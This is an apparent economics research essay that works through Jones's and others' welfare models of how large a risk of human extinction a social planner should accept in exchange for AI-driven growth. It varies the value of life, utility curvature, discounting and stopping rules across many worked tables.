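Lowering v from 6 to 3 raises the threshold much more than any increase in consumption beyond tenfold. With v = 3, the planner would accept a 14.3% risk of extinction to double everyone's consumption. With v = 6, she would accept that risk only for unlimited wealth. If v is 6 and γ is 2, the threshold is only about 0.2 percentage points higher when AI makes people 5,000 times richer than when it makes them 55 times richer. Lowering the VSL from $10 million to $8 million, with consumption of $56,000, raises the threshold by 3.6 percentage points, from 18.3% to 21.9%.

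## Can life in abundance be only a little better than life today?

With γ = 2 and v = 6, unlimited wealth would make a year of life at most 1.17 times as good as a year in the United States now. A planner who expects so little from abundance will not risk much to get it, so the low thresholds depend on whether this ratio is believable. Dividing the utility ceiling, v + 1/(γ−1), by flow utility today, v, gives the general formula for the ceiling ratio:

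R = 1 + 1/((γ−1)v)

If v is 2 and γ is still 2, R rises to 1.5. For the best possible life to be twice as good as today's, (γ−1)v would have to be 1. With γ = 2, that means v = 1, so a year of life would be worth no more than the goods a person consumes in it.

We can judge these numbers by converting them into years of life. Suppose someone with 40 years left could exchange them for a shorter life with unlimited wealth. Ignoring discounting, she would give up at most 5.7 years if R is 1.17, 13.3 years if it is 1.5, and 20 years if it is 2. Some people would surely give up more than 5.7 years, and others might give up none.

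### What the VSL leaves open

A worker who accepts $1,000 a year for an extra 1-in-10,000 risk of death is weighing that risk against slightly more of the things she can already buy. Her choice doesn't show how good life would be with a hundred times her income. The formula for R fills this gap by assuming the same γ at every level of consumption.

If γ were instead 2 up to twice today's average consumption and 1 above that, anyone who consumes less than twice the average would behave exactly as before, with the same v and the same VSL. Data on ordinary workers' wages therefore could not distinguish this case from one in which γ is 2 throughout. But with v = 6, a 55-fold increase in consumption would justify a 26% risk of extinction rather than 14%, and unlimited consumption would justify any risk short of certainty.

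A planner can also choose R directly, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom does with the quality-of-life weights discussed in the section on longer lives. The threshold is then δ* = 1 − 1/R, which doesn't depend on the VSL. If she thinks the best possible life is twice as good as life today, she should accept a risk of up to 50%, whether the VSL is $5 million or $15 million.

If she also wants to keep Jones's utility function, her choice of R and the value of v determine γ, since γ = 1 + 1/((R−1)v). The table gives the γ she would need.

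| v | γ if R = 1.5 (δ* = 33%) | γ if R = 2 (δ* = 50%) | γ if R = 10 (δ* = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.06 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 1.33 | 1.04 |
| 4.5 | 1.44 | 1.22 | 1.02 |
| 6 | 1.33 | 1.17 | 1.02 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

If v is 4.5 or 6, someone who believes that life could be twice as good must also believe that γ is about 1.2. That value is within the range economists consider, but lower than the values Jones emphasizes.

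### The case for a ceiling

Jones shows that a planner with γ of 1 or less would accept any risk short of certain annihilation in return for infinite consumption. He calls this result "unappealing" and says his reaction is consistent with the large economic literature that concentrates on γ above 1. Rejecting a premise because it leads to an intolerable conclusion is reasonable in ethics, but here it shows only that utility has a ceiling and gives no reason to think the ceiling is low. With γ = 1.1 and v = 6, utility has a ceiling, but the threshold is still 62.5%, which many people who reject a threshold of 100% would also find intolerable.

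Estimates of γ from behavior could tell us more. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2, which they say comfortably includes the reasonable estimates. They cite three studies, published in 1988 and 2006, and say that most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1. Their preferred value is 1.5, which gives an R of 1.33 and a threshold of 25% if v is 6. But the evidence on how the VSL changes with income implied a lower γ, of 0.3 to 0.8.

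Part of the trouble is that γ describes both how much people dislike risk and how much they dislike uneven consumption over time. In *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, a talk for the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, the economist Philip Trammell points out that people act as if γ were high for risk, since they hold bonds although stocks earn much more, but low for consumption over time, since they save even though they expect to be richer later. Extinction is a risk, which favors the higher figure, but nobody has estimated γ from a gamble that could raise living standards a hundredfold.

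A thought experiment helps here because it involves neither death nor v. Suppose a coin flip would either give you unlimited wealth for life or permanently halve your consumption. With γ = 2, unlimited wealth adds 1 unit of utility per year and halving consumption subtracts 1, so you would be indifferent. With γ = 3, you would refuse if you could lose more than 29% of your consumption. With γ = 1.5, you would accept a possible loss of up to 75%, and with logarithmic utility you would accept any loss short of everything.

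For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, losing the coin flip at γ = 2 means living on $28,000 permanently. Many cautious people would refuse the bet. If one γ describes all their choices, those who refuse must agree that unlimited wealth is worth at most one extra unit per year, even if "1.17 times as good" sounds absurdly low to them.

### New goods

The coin flip tests what people think of being rich with the goods they know about. Trammell's main argument concerns goods that don't exist yet. He imagines a society whose only consumption good is horses. Its economists would probably find that more horses make people better off, but only up to a limit. A middle-class American today seems better off than anyone could be with any number of horses and nothing else. If so, the invention of other goods has raised the limit on how well off people can be.

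Economists often respond to such examples by saying that official statistics overstate inflation and so understate growth. They would correct the figures by asking how much extra income would compensate people for losing a new good. Trammell replies that sometimes no amount would be enough, because even an infinite budget spent on horses would be worse than a modest budget spent on modern goods. The abstract of his 2023 paper, reprinted on the economics blog Marginal Revolution (*Growth models and new goods*, 2023), concludes that growth models typically understate the welfare benefits of growth.

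In his model, people spread their total consumption C evenly over a range of L different products. Each product has its own utility curve, which levels off as consumption of it rises. Utility depends on consumption per product, C/L, multiplied by the number of products, so the ceiling rises in proportion to L. To persuade people to save, the interest rate r must cover their time preference ρ and the fall in marginal utility as they get richer:

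r = ρ + γ × (growth of C − growth of L)

Suppose the interest rate is 5%, time preference is 1% and consumption grows by 2% a year. An economist who ignores new products would calculate a γ of (5 − 1)/2 = 2. If the product range also grows by 1% a year, consumption per product grows by only 1%, and the true γ is 4. New products therefore make people look less averse to unequal consumption over time than they are to risk, as Trammell says.

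The threshold depends on whether AI brings new goods. If it brings only more of today's goods, the relevant γ in the example is 4, and with v = 6 the threshold falls from 14% to 5%. If it also brings new goods, the utility ceiling rises, which raises the threshold. Combining Trammell's model with Jones's implies that unlimited consumption and twice as many products would double the ceiling. With γ = 2, R would then be 3.0, 2.3 and 2.2 for v of 2, 6 and 10, giving thresholds of 67%, 57% and 55%. The value of being alive would hardly matter, because doubling the ceiling is worth at least a 50% risk whatever v is.

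That calculation assumes that all of a person's wellbeing comes from products, so that twice as many products would double even the part she gets from friends or from simply being alive. A more modest assumption is that each new good adds a limited amount. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) uses an example of this kind, in which an economy that produces only food invents string quartets, and the utility from each good starts at zero and has its own upper limit. If the new goods that AI brings could add at most 1 unit, as much as unlimited wealth adds through today's goods when γ is 2, the threshold would again depend on v, at 50% for v = 2, 25% for v = 6 and 17% for v = 10.

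Nobody has measured how far new goods raise the ceiling, and some don't raise it at all. Trammell's example is a loaf of bread twice the usual size, which gives people nothing that two ordinary loaves wouldn't. Part of the advantage Americans have over the horse owners comes from modern medicine, and Jones counts longer lives separately from consumption. New goods would keep arriving without AI, so the planner should count only the ones that AI brings sooner or that people would never invent otherwise.

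Trammell agrees with Jones about today's goods. In *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (trammell, 2025), he guesses that utility from existing goods has an upper limit, and he finds it "very plausible" that people are already close to it. He also guesses that new goods could raise utility above that limit, and that this has happened many times before. Both would therefore agree that a year with unlimited amounts of today's goods could be only slightly better than a year now, odd as that sounds at first.

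Jess Riedel, in a reply to Trammell's post, mentions people whose goals have no natural limit, such as exploring the Andromeda galaxy. If such people's wellbeing keeps rising without limit as they get more resources, even a few of them would remove the ceiling on the planner's total, since she adds up everyone's utility. She could then justify any risk of extinction short of certainty by the benefit to a handful of explorers, which is a good reason to doubt that adding up utilities is the right way to make this decision.

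### New kinds of people

Some online critics of Jones's paper object more broadly that we cannot predict the welfare of beings after a technological singularity from how wealth affects people now. Those beings might be digital, copy themselves and redesign their own minds. A mind that can change what it enjoys might not get bored with more material goods, or might want something else.

The planner could reply that she is deciding for people alive now, whose preferences are the only ones she can consult. This reply works if the benefits of AI go mainly to them, but it fails if most of the beings in U₁ are new kinds of people. In that case, the number of such beings may matter more than R. The objection also provides no other value for R, so accepting it removes the argument for a 14% threshold without supporting a 90% threshold.

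### Logarithmic utility

With logarithmic utility (γ = 1), flow utility is v + ln c, and when AI multiplies consumption by k the threshold is

δ* = ln k / (v + ln k)

As k grows without limit, the threshold approaches 100% for every v. Planners with a v of 2 and a v of 10 would both accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for infinite consumption.

For any finite increase in consumption, v still matters, and the highest acceptable risk rises slowly as the increase gets larger. With v = 6, a planner would accept a 90% risk only if they expected AI to multiply consumption by about 3 × 10²³, which would take 540 years of growth at 10% a year. With v = 3, a factor of about 5 × 10¹¹ is enough, but even that is far beyond any forecast of what AI could do in a human lifetime.

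The table gives thresholds for an immediate 55-fold increase in consumption.

| v | γ = 1 (no ceiling) | γ = 1.1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 62% | 46% | 33% |
| 3 | 57% | 52% | 37% | 25% |
| 4.5 | 47% | 42% | 28% | 18% |
| 6 | 40% | 35% | 22% | 14% |
| 10 | 29% | 25% | 15% | 9% |

The threshold changes smoothly as γ falls from 1.1, where utility has a ceiling, to 1, where it doesn't. Jones's sharp contrast between bounded and unbounded utility appears only when consumption is infinite. With γ = 1.01, utility is bounded, but people would need to be about 10³⁰ times richer to get even half of the possible gain. For wealth that AI could conceivably produce, how quickly utility levels off matters more than whether it has a ceiling. Within each column, the threshold still changes by a factor of more than 2 between the lowest and highest values of v.

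### Growiec and Prettner's much lower thresholds

Bounded utility seems to matter far more in *The Economics of p(doom)*. Growiec and Prettner compare 30% annual growth with AI to 1.75% without it, and discount future welfare at 3% a year. With logarithmic utility, their planner accepts a 45% risk of immediate extinction. At their preferred γ of 1.5, she accepts only 0.28% (one passage gives 0.0028%, but the paper's table and later discussion give 0.28%), and at γ = 2 only about 0.001%. At γ = 0.7, she accepts any risk short of certainty, because welfare with AI is infinite.

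Growiec and Prettner conclude that with a realistic degree of risk aversion the planner would avoid advanced AI unless it was almost completely safe. They say only unbounded utility can overturn this result. But their thresholds are also low because of where they set the zero point of utility. They set it at the minimum consumption needed to survive and do not use the VSL, whereas Jones chooses the constant in the utility function to match the VSL.

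Their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times this minimum. For someone who consumes $56,000 a year, subsistence would be about $1.20 a year. At that ratio, v would be about 11 if γ is 1, about 430 if γ is 1.5, and about 47,000 if γ is 2. With 40 years of life left, a v of 430 implies a VSL of nearly $1 billion, about 70 times the official value in the United States.

The next table keeps their growth and discount rates and sets the constant to match the usual values of v instead.

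| v | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78% | 33% | 19% |
| 3 | 72% | 26% | 14% |
| 4.5 | 65% | 20% | 10% |
| 6 | 59% | 16% | 8% |
| 10 | 47% | 10% | 5% |
| Growiec and Prettner's own constant | 45% | 0.28% | 0.001% |

With v = 6 and γ = 1.5, the planner accepts a 16% risk, more than 50 times their figure of 0.28%. Bounded utility still lowers the threshold from 59% to 16%, but most of the further fall to 0.28% comes from valuing life at hundreds of times consumption. Readers who trust the wage studies even roughly should prefer the higher figures.

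Their finding about spending on safety holds up better, because they calculated it with logarithmic utility, where their v of about 11 is only slightly above the usual range. With the same growth and discount rates, their planner would give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction. With v = 6, she would still give up about 80%. The same planner would accept a risk of 45% or more if the only alternative were to forgo AI. She would do both because she values the future with AI so highly. Under logarithmic utility, losing even four-fifths of a rapidly growing income reduces her welfare little compared with losing that future.

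## The threshold when growth is gradual

The simple formula, δ* = 1/(1 + (γ−1)v), leaves out growth without AI and the time that AI would take to make people rich. Jones includes both in the second model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, and each lowers the threshold. With v = 6 and γ = 2, his threshold is 4.9% if AI brings growth of 10% a year, about a third of the 14.3% from the simple formula.

### The model

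The planner faces the same one-time gamble as before. Without the AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year for ever. With it, if people survive, consumption grows by 10% a year for ever or, in a more extreme version, jumps to infinity at once. The death rate is 1% a year in every case, which gives an average life of 100 years. (Jones also considers an AI that lowers the death rate, which raises the threshold a great deal.)

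The planner discounts future utility at an effective rate, D, which equals time preference minus the birth rate plus the death rate. Births give the future more weight because more people will be alive to enjoy it, and deaths give it less. Jones sets time preference minus the birth rate at 1% and the death rate at 1%, so D is 2%. One unit of utility a year forever is then worth 1/0.02 = 50 units today.

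With consumption today equal to 1 and growth at rate g, total wellbeing for each person now alive is

U(g) = ū/D − [1/(γ−1)] / [D + (γ−1)g]

The first term is the wellbeing people would have if they lived at the utility ceiling from the start. The second term subtracts the amount by which they fall short of that ceiling. This shortfall is 1/(γ−1) in the first year and shrinks as people get richer. When γ is 2, it halves each time consumption doubles, which takes about 35 years at 2% growth and 7 years at 10%.

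With v = 6 and γ = 2, the ceiling is 7, so the first term is 7 × 50 = 350. The total shortfall to subtract from it is 25 without AI, 8.3 with 10% growth and zero with a jump to infinite consumption. Total wellbeing is therefore 325 without AI, 341.7 with 10% growth and 350 with the jump. The threshold is 1 − 325/341.7, or 4.9%, for 10% growth and 1 − 325/350, or 7.1%, for the jump.

Jones reports these thresholds, all with v = 6:

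| γ | 10% growth with AI | Jump to infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% |

These figures qualify his remark in the SIEPR article that growth of 10% a year would be as good as a singularity. If γ is 2, such growth brings only two-thirds of the benefit of the jump, because people have to wait for the gains. If utility is almost logarithmic, the share is far smaller. Faster growth would close some of the gap. With v = 6 and γ = 2, the threshold would be 6.3% if growth were 30% a year, and 2.5% if AI raised growth only to 4%.

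### The two factors

For the jump, the threshold has a short formula. Wellbeing with AI is ū/D, so the threshold is the total shortfall without AI divided by ū/D:

δ* = [1/(γ−1)] / [D + (γ−1)g₀] × D/ū

Here g₀ is growth without AI. Since (γ−1)ū equals 1 + (γ−1)v, this becomes

δ* = [1 / (1 + (γ−1)v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀/D)]

The first factor is the simple threshold. The second reduces it because people would have grown richer anyway, so AI provides only part of the benefit counted in the simple formula. With γ = 2 and both g₀ and D at 2%, the second factor is one half, and the threshold falls from 14.3% to 7.1%. With γ = 3, the second factor is one third, because ordinary growth brings people close to the ceiling sooner.

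The assumed growth rate without AI therefore matters, and 2% a year may be too high or too low. Jones has written about falling birth rates, which could slow growth by leaving fewer people to have ideas. With v = 6 and γ = 2, growth of 1% without AI would raise the threshold for the jump to 9.5%. But a society could forgo the most dangerous AI and still use safer systems. In slides from August 2025, Jones asks whether focusing on narrow AI, for example in medical research, would reduce the risk. If safer systems could raise growth to 4% by themselves, the threshold would be 4.8% for the jump and 2.4% for 10% growth.

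### Thresholds for the five values of v

Jones's formulas give the following thresholds for the jump, with his growth and discount rates.

| v | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 16.7% | 6.7% |
| 3 | 26.7% | 12.5% | 4.8% |
| 4.5 | 20.5% | 9.1% | 3.3% |
| 6 | 16.7% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 11.1% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

With 10% growth, the threshold at γ = 2 is 1/(3v + 2.5). In the logarithmic case, flow utility in year t is v + gt and its discounted sum is v/D + g/D², so the threshold is 4/(v + 5).

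| v | γ = 1 | γ = 1.5 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57.1% | 22.2% | 11.8% | 4.9% |
| 3 | 50.0% | 17.2% | 8.7% | 3.5% |
| 4.5 | 42.1% | 12.9% | 6.3% | 2.4% |
| 6 | 36.4% | 10.3% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 6.7% | 3.1% | 1.2% |

With γ = 2, lowering v, the value of being alive, from 6 to 4.5 raises the threshold for 10% growth from 4.9% to 6.3%. Halving v to 3 raises it to 8.7%, which is more than the 7.1% reached by keeping v at 6 and replacing 10% growth with infinite consumption.

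### Discounting

In the formula for the jump, v appears only in the first factor and D only in the second, so a change in v changes the threshold by the same proportion at every discount rate. If γ is 2, lowering v from 6 to 3 multiplies the threshold by 1.75. The discount rate still has a large effect on the threshold itself, as these results for γ = 2 show.

| v | D = 4% | D = 2% | D = 1% | D = 0.5% | D = 0.1% |
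|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 22.2% | 16.7% | 11.1% | 6.7% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 12.5% | 8.3% | 5.0% | 1.2% |
| 4.5 | 12.1% | 9.1% | 6.1% | 3.6% | 0.9% |
| 6 | 9.5% | 7.1% | 4.8% | 2.9% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 6.1% | 4.5% | 3.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% |

Jones ran one test of this kind, with D at 0.55%. His thresholds for the jump fell to 3.1% with γ = 2 and to 0.9% with γ = 3, but with γ = 1.01 the threshold fell only from 93% to 91%. For any γ above 1, the threshold approaches zero as D approaches zero.

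The threshold falls as the planner becomes more patient because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the ceiling without AI. AI then only brings forward a good life that people would have reached later, whereas extinction is permanent. The more weight the planner puts on distant centuries, the less it matters to reach that life sooner. If growth without AI were zero, the second factor would be 1, and the threshold would stay at 14.3% however patient the planner was. Tom Houlden gives a similar explanation in his summary of Jones's paper. Lower discounting adds more to wellbeing without AI, since later generations would be richer than we are, than it adds to a future in which every generation has infinite consumption. Jones instead attributes the fall to the infinite future at stake and to the fact that infinite consumption yields only finite utility, which is incomplete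 because AI would improve the same infinite future that it puts at risk.

The fall to zero depends on growth lasting forever without AI. If growth stopped after a century, people would be about 7.4 times as rich as they are now. With v = 6 and γ = 2, their utility would stay at 6.86, just below the ceiling of 7. Even a planner who did not discount the future would then accept a 1.9% extinction risk for the jump.

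As Houlden notes, a 1% yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI has the same effect as discounting the future by an extra 1% a year. It would raise D from 2% to 3% and, with v = 6 and γ = 2, raise the threshold for the jump from 7.1% to 8.6%. This assumes that AI leaves that risk unchanged. If AI reduced it, for instance by helping to prevent pandemics, the threshold would rise further.

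### Why logarithmic utility reverses the effect

When γ is 1, patience makes the planner more willing to gamble. With growth of g₁ with AI and g₀ without it, the threshold is

δ* = (g₁ − g₀) / (g₁ + vD)

As D approaches zero, so does vD, and the threshold approaches (10 − 2)/10, or 80%, for every value of v. With D at 0.5%, it is 73% if v is 2, 62% if v is 6 and 53% if v is 10. Without a ceiling, the gap in utility between fast and ordinary growth widens every year, and a more patient planner gives more weight to the later years. As she becomes more patient, the value of being alive today matters less and less to her, because it is a fixed amount per year and the benefits of growth increase without limit.

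But this result depends on 10% growth continuing far beyond any period we can sensibly forecast. With D at 2%, half of the planner's discounted gain comes after year 84, when people would consume more than 4,000 times as much as they do now. If AI raised growth to 10% for only 40 years and growth then returned to 2%, the logarithmic threshold with v = 6 would fall from 36% to 24%. That threshold would also approach zero as D approached zero, as happens when utility has a ceiling. With γ = 2, the same change lowers the threshold only from 4.9% to 4.8%, because people would already be near the ceiling after 40 years. The low thresholds are much less sensitive than the high ones to assumptions about the distant future.

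A patient planner may accept more risk for growth and still give up more consumption to reduce that risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner found that a planner who discounts the future less would give up more consumption to avoid an extinction risk that mounts over time.

### Later versions of the model

Jones revised this model after the 2023 working paper. According to Houlden, the new planner adds up the lifetime wellbeing of each generation and uses two discount rates. People discount their own later years at one rate, and the planner discounts later generations at another. With a constant number of births, the threshold for the jump then has three factors:

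δ* = [1 / (1 + (γ−1)v)] × [1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀/D₁)] × [1 / (1 + (γ−1)g₀/D₂)]

D₁ is people's discount rate for their own future plus the death rate, and D₂ is the planner's discount rate for later generations. Growth without AI now counts twice, because people get richer during their lives and each generation starts out richer than the last.

Suppose D₁ is 2% and D₂ is 1%. With v = 6 and γ = 2, the threshold is 2.4% for the jump and 2.2% for 10% growth. Both are close to the "2% or less" that Jones's August 2025 slides give when γ is 2 or 3. Both are also less than half of the 4.9% in the working paper, which uses the same v. The threshold for the jump is 5.6% at v = 2 and 1.5% at v = 10, so v has the same proportional effect on it as before.

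These summaries of the revised model do not mention results for any other v. Houlden uses 6 throughout, Jones's abstract for the journal version does not mention the parameter, and the slides describe how the threshold changes with γ and death rates. Summaries can omit robustness checks, so this is only weak evidence that the article has none.

### Comparing v with γ

With 10% growth, raising v from 2 to 10 divides the threshold by 2.1 if utility is logarithmic (γ = 1), by 3.8 if γ is 2 and by 4.3 if γ is 3. Raising γ from 1 to 3 divides it by about 12 if v is 2 and by about 23 if v is 10. γ therefore accounts for much more of the spread, though the comparison depends on the range chosen for each parameter, and not everyone will want to include logarithmic utility or a v of 2. Over narrower ranges, the threshold halves when γ rises from 1.5 to 2 and falls by less than a quarter when v rises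 from 4.5 to 6, its two best-supported values.

Ordinary growth is part of the reason. In the simple formula, doubling v and doubling γ−1 have the same effect, but in the two-factor formula γ−1 appears twice and v only once. Starting from v = 6 and γ = 2, doubling v lowers the threshold for the jump from 7.1% to 3.8%, and doubling γ−1 lowers it to 2.6%. If v is 3 instead of 6, keeping the threshold at 7.1% requires a γ of about 2.5, whereas the simple formula would require a γ of 3 to offset the same change in v.

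How much v matters for the decision depends on γ. Across the five values of v, the threshold for 10% growth is at most 5% with γ = 3 and at least 26% with logarithmic utility. A planner who believes that the risk is 8% would therefore refuse with γ = 3 and go ahead with logarithmic utility, whichever of the five values she chose. With γ = 2, she would go ahead if v were 3 and refuse if it were 4.5.

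## How long to keep a risky AI running

A planner who can turn an AI off could run it for a few years, keep the growth it had brought and stop before the accumulated danger got too high. Jones studied this choice in his first model, where v, the value of being alive, determines whether the planner turns the AI on at all.

### The stopping rule

Running the AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate g and carries a yearly probability δ of extinction, unlike the threshold δ*, which was a one-time risk. If the planner runs the AI for T years, consumption grows from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT). With g = 10% and δ = 1%, ten years of use would multiply consumption by 2.7 and leave a 90% chance of survival.

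Jones made the model almost static. The planner chooses T in advance, all the growth and all the risk arrive at once, and survivors consume the same amount for ever. Notes on his lecture at Markus’ Academy therefore describe T as the intensity with which she uses the AI, which she can think of as years of use. She chooses T to maximize

e^(−δT) × u(c₀e^(gT)) × N/ρ

where N is the number of people and ρ is the discount rate. As in the formula for unlimited wealth, neither affects her choice.

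One more year of use costs each person a probability δ of losing her flow utility, u(c). It also raises her consumption by g × c, and each extra dollar adds u′(c) to her utility. The planner should continue as long as the gain is larger:

g × c × u′(c) > δ × u(c)

Dividing both sides by δ × c × u′(c) leaves g/δ on the left and v(c), the value of being alive at that level of consumption, on the right. She should therefore stop at the consumption level c* where

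v(c*) = g/δ

Jones calls g/δ the "A.I. Benefit-Cost" ratio. If the ratio is 10, the planner runs the AI until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

She eventually stops because v rises as people get richer. If c is consumption relative to today's, then with logarithmic utility (γ = 1), v(c) is today's v plus ln c, so it rises slowly. With γ = 2, v(c) is (v + 1)c − 1, where v is again today's value. Richer people have more to lose from extinction and gain less from further growth, so eventually another year of use is no longer worth the danger.

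If v today is already g/δ or higher, even the first year isn't worth the risk. Later years would be worse, so the planner never turns the AI on. The condition for starting, v < g/δ, does not depend on the curvature γ. Curvature affected the thresholds for the one-time gamble more than v did, but in this model it affects only how long the planner runs the AI after starting it.

### Jones's results

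Jones made the deliberately optimistic assumption that the AI raises growth to 10% a year. He combined this with v = 6 and yearly extinction risks of 1% and 2%.

| γ | Years of use if δ = 1% | Increase in consumption | Total extinction risk | Years of use if δ = 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

With logarithmic utility and a 1% yearly risk, the planner accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for living standards 55 times higher. With γ = 2, she accepts only a 4% chance, although she would accept up to 14% in the one-time gamble for unlimited wealth. Being able to stop the AI makes her more cautious, because she can take the most valuable growth and refuse the rest.

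If the yearly risk is 2%, g/δ is 5. This is below 6, so she never uses the AI, whatever γ is. Jones concludes that the outcome under logarithmic utility is very sensitive to the yearly risk, since raising it from 1% to 2% changes the best choice from 40 years of use to immediate shutdown.

### Other values of v

This table gives the stopping rule's results for the five values of v at a yearly risk of 1%, with the total extinction risk in brackets.

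| v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80 years (55%) | 13.0 years (12%) | 7.2 years (7%) |
| 3 | 70 years (50%) | 10.1 years (10%) | 5.5 years (5%) |
| 4.5 | 55 years (42%) | 6.9 years (7%) | 3.7 years (4%) |
| 6 | 40 years (33%) | 4.5 years (4%) | 2.4 years (2%) |
| 10 | never | never | never |

With a yearly risk of 2%, the results are:

| v | γ = 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
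| 2 | 30 years (45%) | 6.9 years (13%) | 3.9 years (8%) |
| 3 | 20 years (33%) | 4.1 years (8%) | 2.3 years (4%) |
| 4.5 | 5 years (10%) | 0.9 years (2%) | 0.5 years (1%) |
| 6 | never | never | never |
| 10 | never | never | never |

A 2% yearly risk justifies shutting the AI down immediately only if v is at least 5. With logarithmic utility, the planner would run the AI for five years at v = 4.5, the value implied by the figures in Jones's 2025 paper, and for 20 years at v = 3. The conclusion is fragile because the two best-supported values of v, 4.5 and 6, lie on either side of 5.

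With logarithmic utility, the total risk that the planner accepts is

1 − e^(−(1 − vδ/g))

The total risk she accepts depends on v and δ only through their product, so halving v has the same effect on it as halving the yearly risk. At v = 3 and δ = 2% she accepts 33%, the same as at v = 6 and δ = 1%, but her consumption increases 7-fold rather than 55-fold. Jones emphasized the sensitivity to δ, and the total risk is equally sensitive to v. The formula also implies that she never accepts a total risk above 63%, however safe each year of use is.

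Close to the reversal, the planner gains little by using the AI. If v is 4.5 and the yearly risk is 2%, five years of use carry a 9.5% risk of extinction and raise expected flow utility only from 4.50 to 4.52. That gain is worth the same as a permanent 2.4% rise in consumption, slightly more than one year of ordinary growth. If v is 6, the same five years lower expected flow utility from 6 to 5.88, a loss about five times as large as the gain at 4.5. A planner who thought both values equally likely should leave the AI off.

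The size of the risk is also far less certain than v. With 10% growth, the highest yearly risk at which the planner would start is 5% if v is 2, 3.3% if v is 3, 2.2% if v is 4.5, 1.7% if v is 6 and 1% if v is 10. The limits for the two best-supported values differ by about half a percentage point, and nobody can estimate the danger of a future AI that precisely. If growth were 30% a year and the yearly risk 1%, g/δ would be 30, and the planner would use the AI at all five values of v.

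All these results assume that γ is at least 1. If the yearly risk is 1% and γ is below 0.9, survivors' utility eventually grows faster than their chance of survival falls, so the planner never turns the AI off, whatever v is. The evidence on income implies a low γ, which, taken literally, means she would run the AI until extinction was practically certain.

### Growth while the AI is off

In Jones's first model, the economy stops growing when the planner turns the AI off, so the planner must choose between risky growth and no growth. Houlden instead assumed 2% growth whenever the AI is off, and spread the extinction risk over the years the AI runs.

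Houlden's largest change came with 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk. With nearly logarithmic utility (γ = 1.01), the running time fell from 37 years to 15. In another case, a planner who had been willing to use the AI for a while now refused it altogether. The effect is smaller if the AI brings much faster growth, because people are already so rich when it is turned off that another 2% a year adds little. Houlden describes the overall effect on the results as fairly modest.

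It is large enough to change the decision at several plausible values of v. With logarithmic utility, the stopping rule under his assumptions becomes

v(c*) = (g − g₀)/δ − g₀/ρ

where g₀ is growth without the AI. The AI now gets credit only for the growth it adds, 8 percentage points rather than 10. The last term reflects the fact that future generations would have become richer anyway, so extinction destroys more. If g₀ is zero, the formula reduces to Jones's rule, which means that spreading the risk over time makes no difference by itself.

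A discount rate of 5% reproduces Houlden's result of 15 years. The next table uses that rate and gives the value of v at which the planner is no longer willing to turn the AI on.

| Yearly risk | No growth without AI (any γ) | 2% growth, γ = 1 | 2% growth, γ = 2 | 2% growth, γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| 2% | 5 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

Without ordinary growth, lowering v from 6 to 4.5 is enough to make the planner use an AI with a 2% yearly risk. With ordinary growth, she rejects that AI at both values. At v = 3 with logarithmic utility, she would still use it, but ordinary growth shortens the period from 20 years to 6. If the yearly risk is 1%, ordinary growth makes her decision to use the AI depend on whether v is 4.5 or 6. With γ = 2, she would run it for about a year and a half if v is 4.5 and never if v is 6.

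The planner's patience now matters too. With logarithmic utility and a discount rate of 2%, she refuses an AI with a 1% yearly risk if v is 7 or more. A more patient planner, with a discount rate of 1%, refuses it if v is 6 or more. At that rate, a planner with Jones's benchmark v would never start the AI, whereas his table has her using it for 40 years.

### Waiting for a safer AI

Houlden also let the planner delay the AI to make it safer. He first considered an AI that brings 30% growth and a six-month pause that lowers its yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%. The pause improved welfare only if γ was low and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger reduction in risk. The largest gain was 3.27% of the discounted value of the future. Otherwise, welfare fell because the pause postponed the growth.

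Houlden then calculated the best length for a pause, assuming that the yearly risk falls by 10% or 20% for each year of waiting. In one case the planner waited 13 years, which cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.27%, but in many others the planner didn't wait at all. In August 2025 Houlden reported an error in the code for these results. The program had compared only pauses of similar length instead of searching all possible lengths, so it missed some worthwhile pauses. His original table therefore understates the case for pausing. He reported no error in his results on how long to keep the AI running.

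In Jones's first model, a planner with a higher v has to wait longer before using the AI is worthwhile. If the yearly risk starts at 2% and falls by 10% a year, a planner with v = 4.5 could start at once, one with v = 6 would have to wait almost two years, and one with v = 10 about seven. People also get richer during the wait, which raises v. If γ is 2 and the economy grows by 2% a year, v rises from 4.5 to 5 in a little over four years. A pause of that length that did nothing for safety would make a 2% yearly risk unacceptable.

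### Dangers that remain when the AI is off

In Jones's model, a planner who stops running the AI keeps her wealth and faces no further risk. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) criticizes the assumption, common in this literature, that stagnation is perfectly safe. If dangerous technologies already exist, growth can reduce the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people rich enough to spend more on safety. The paper concludes that the risk-minimizing growth rate is typically positive and may be high.

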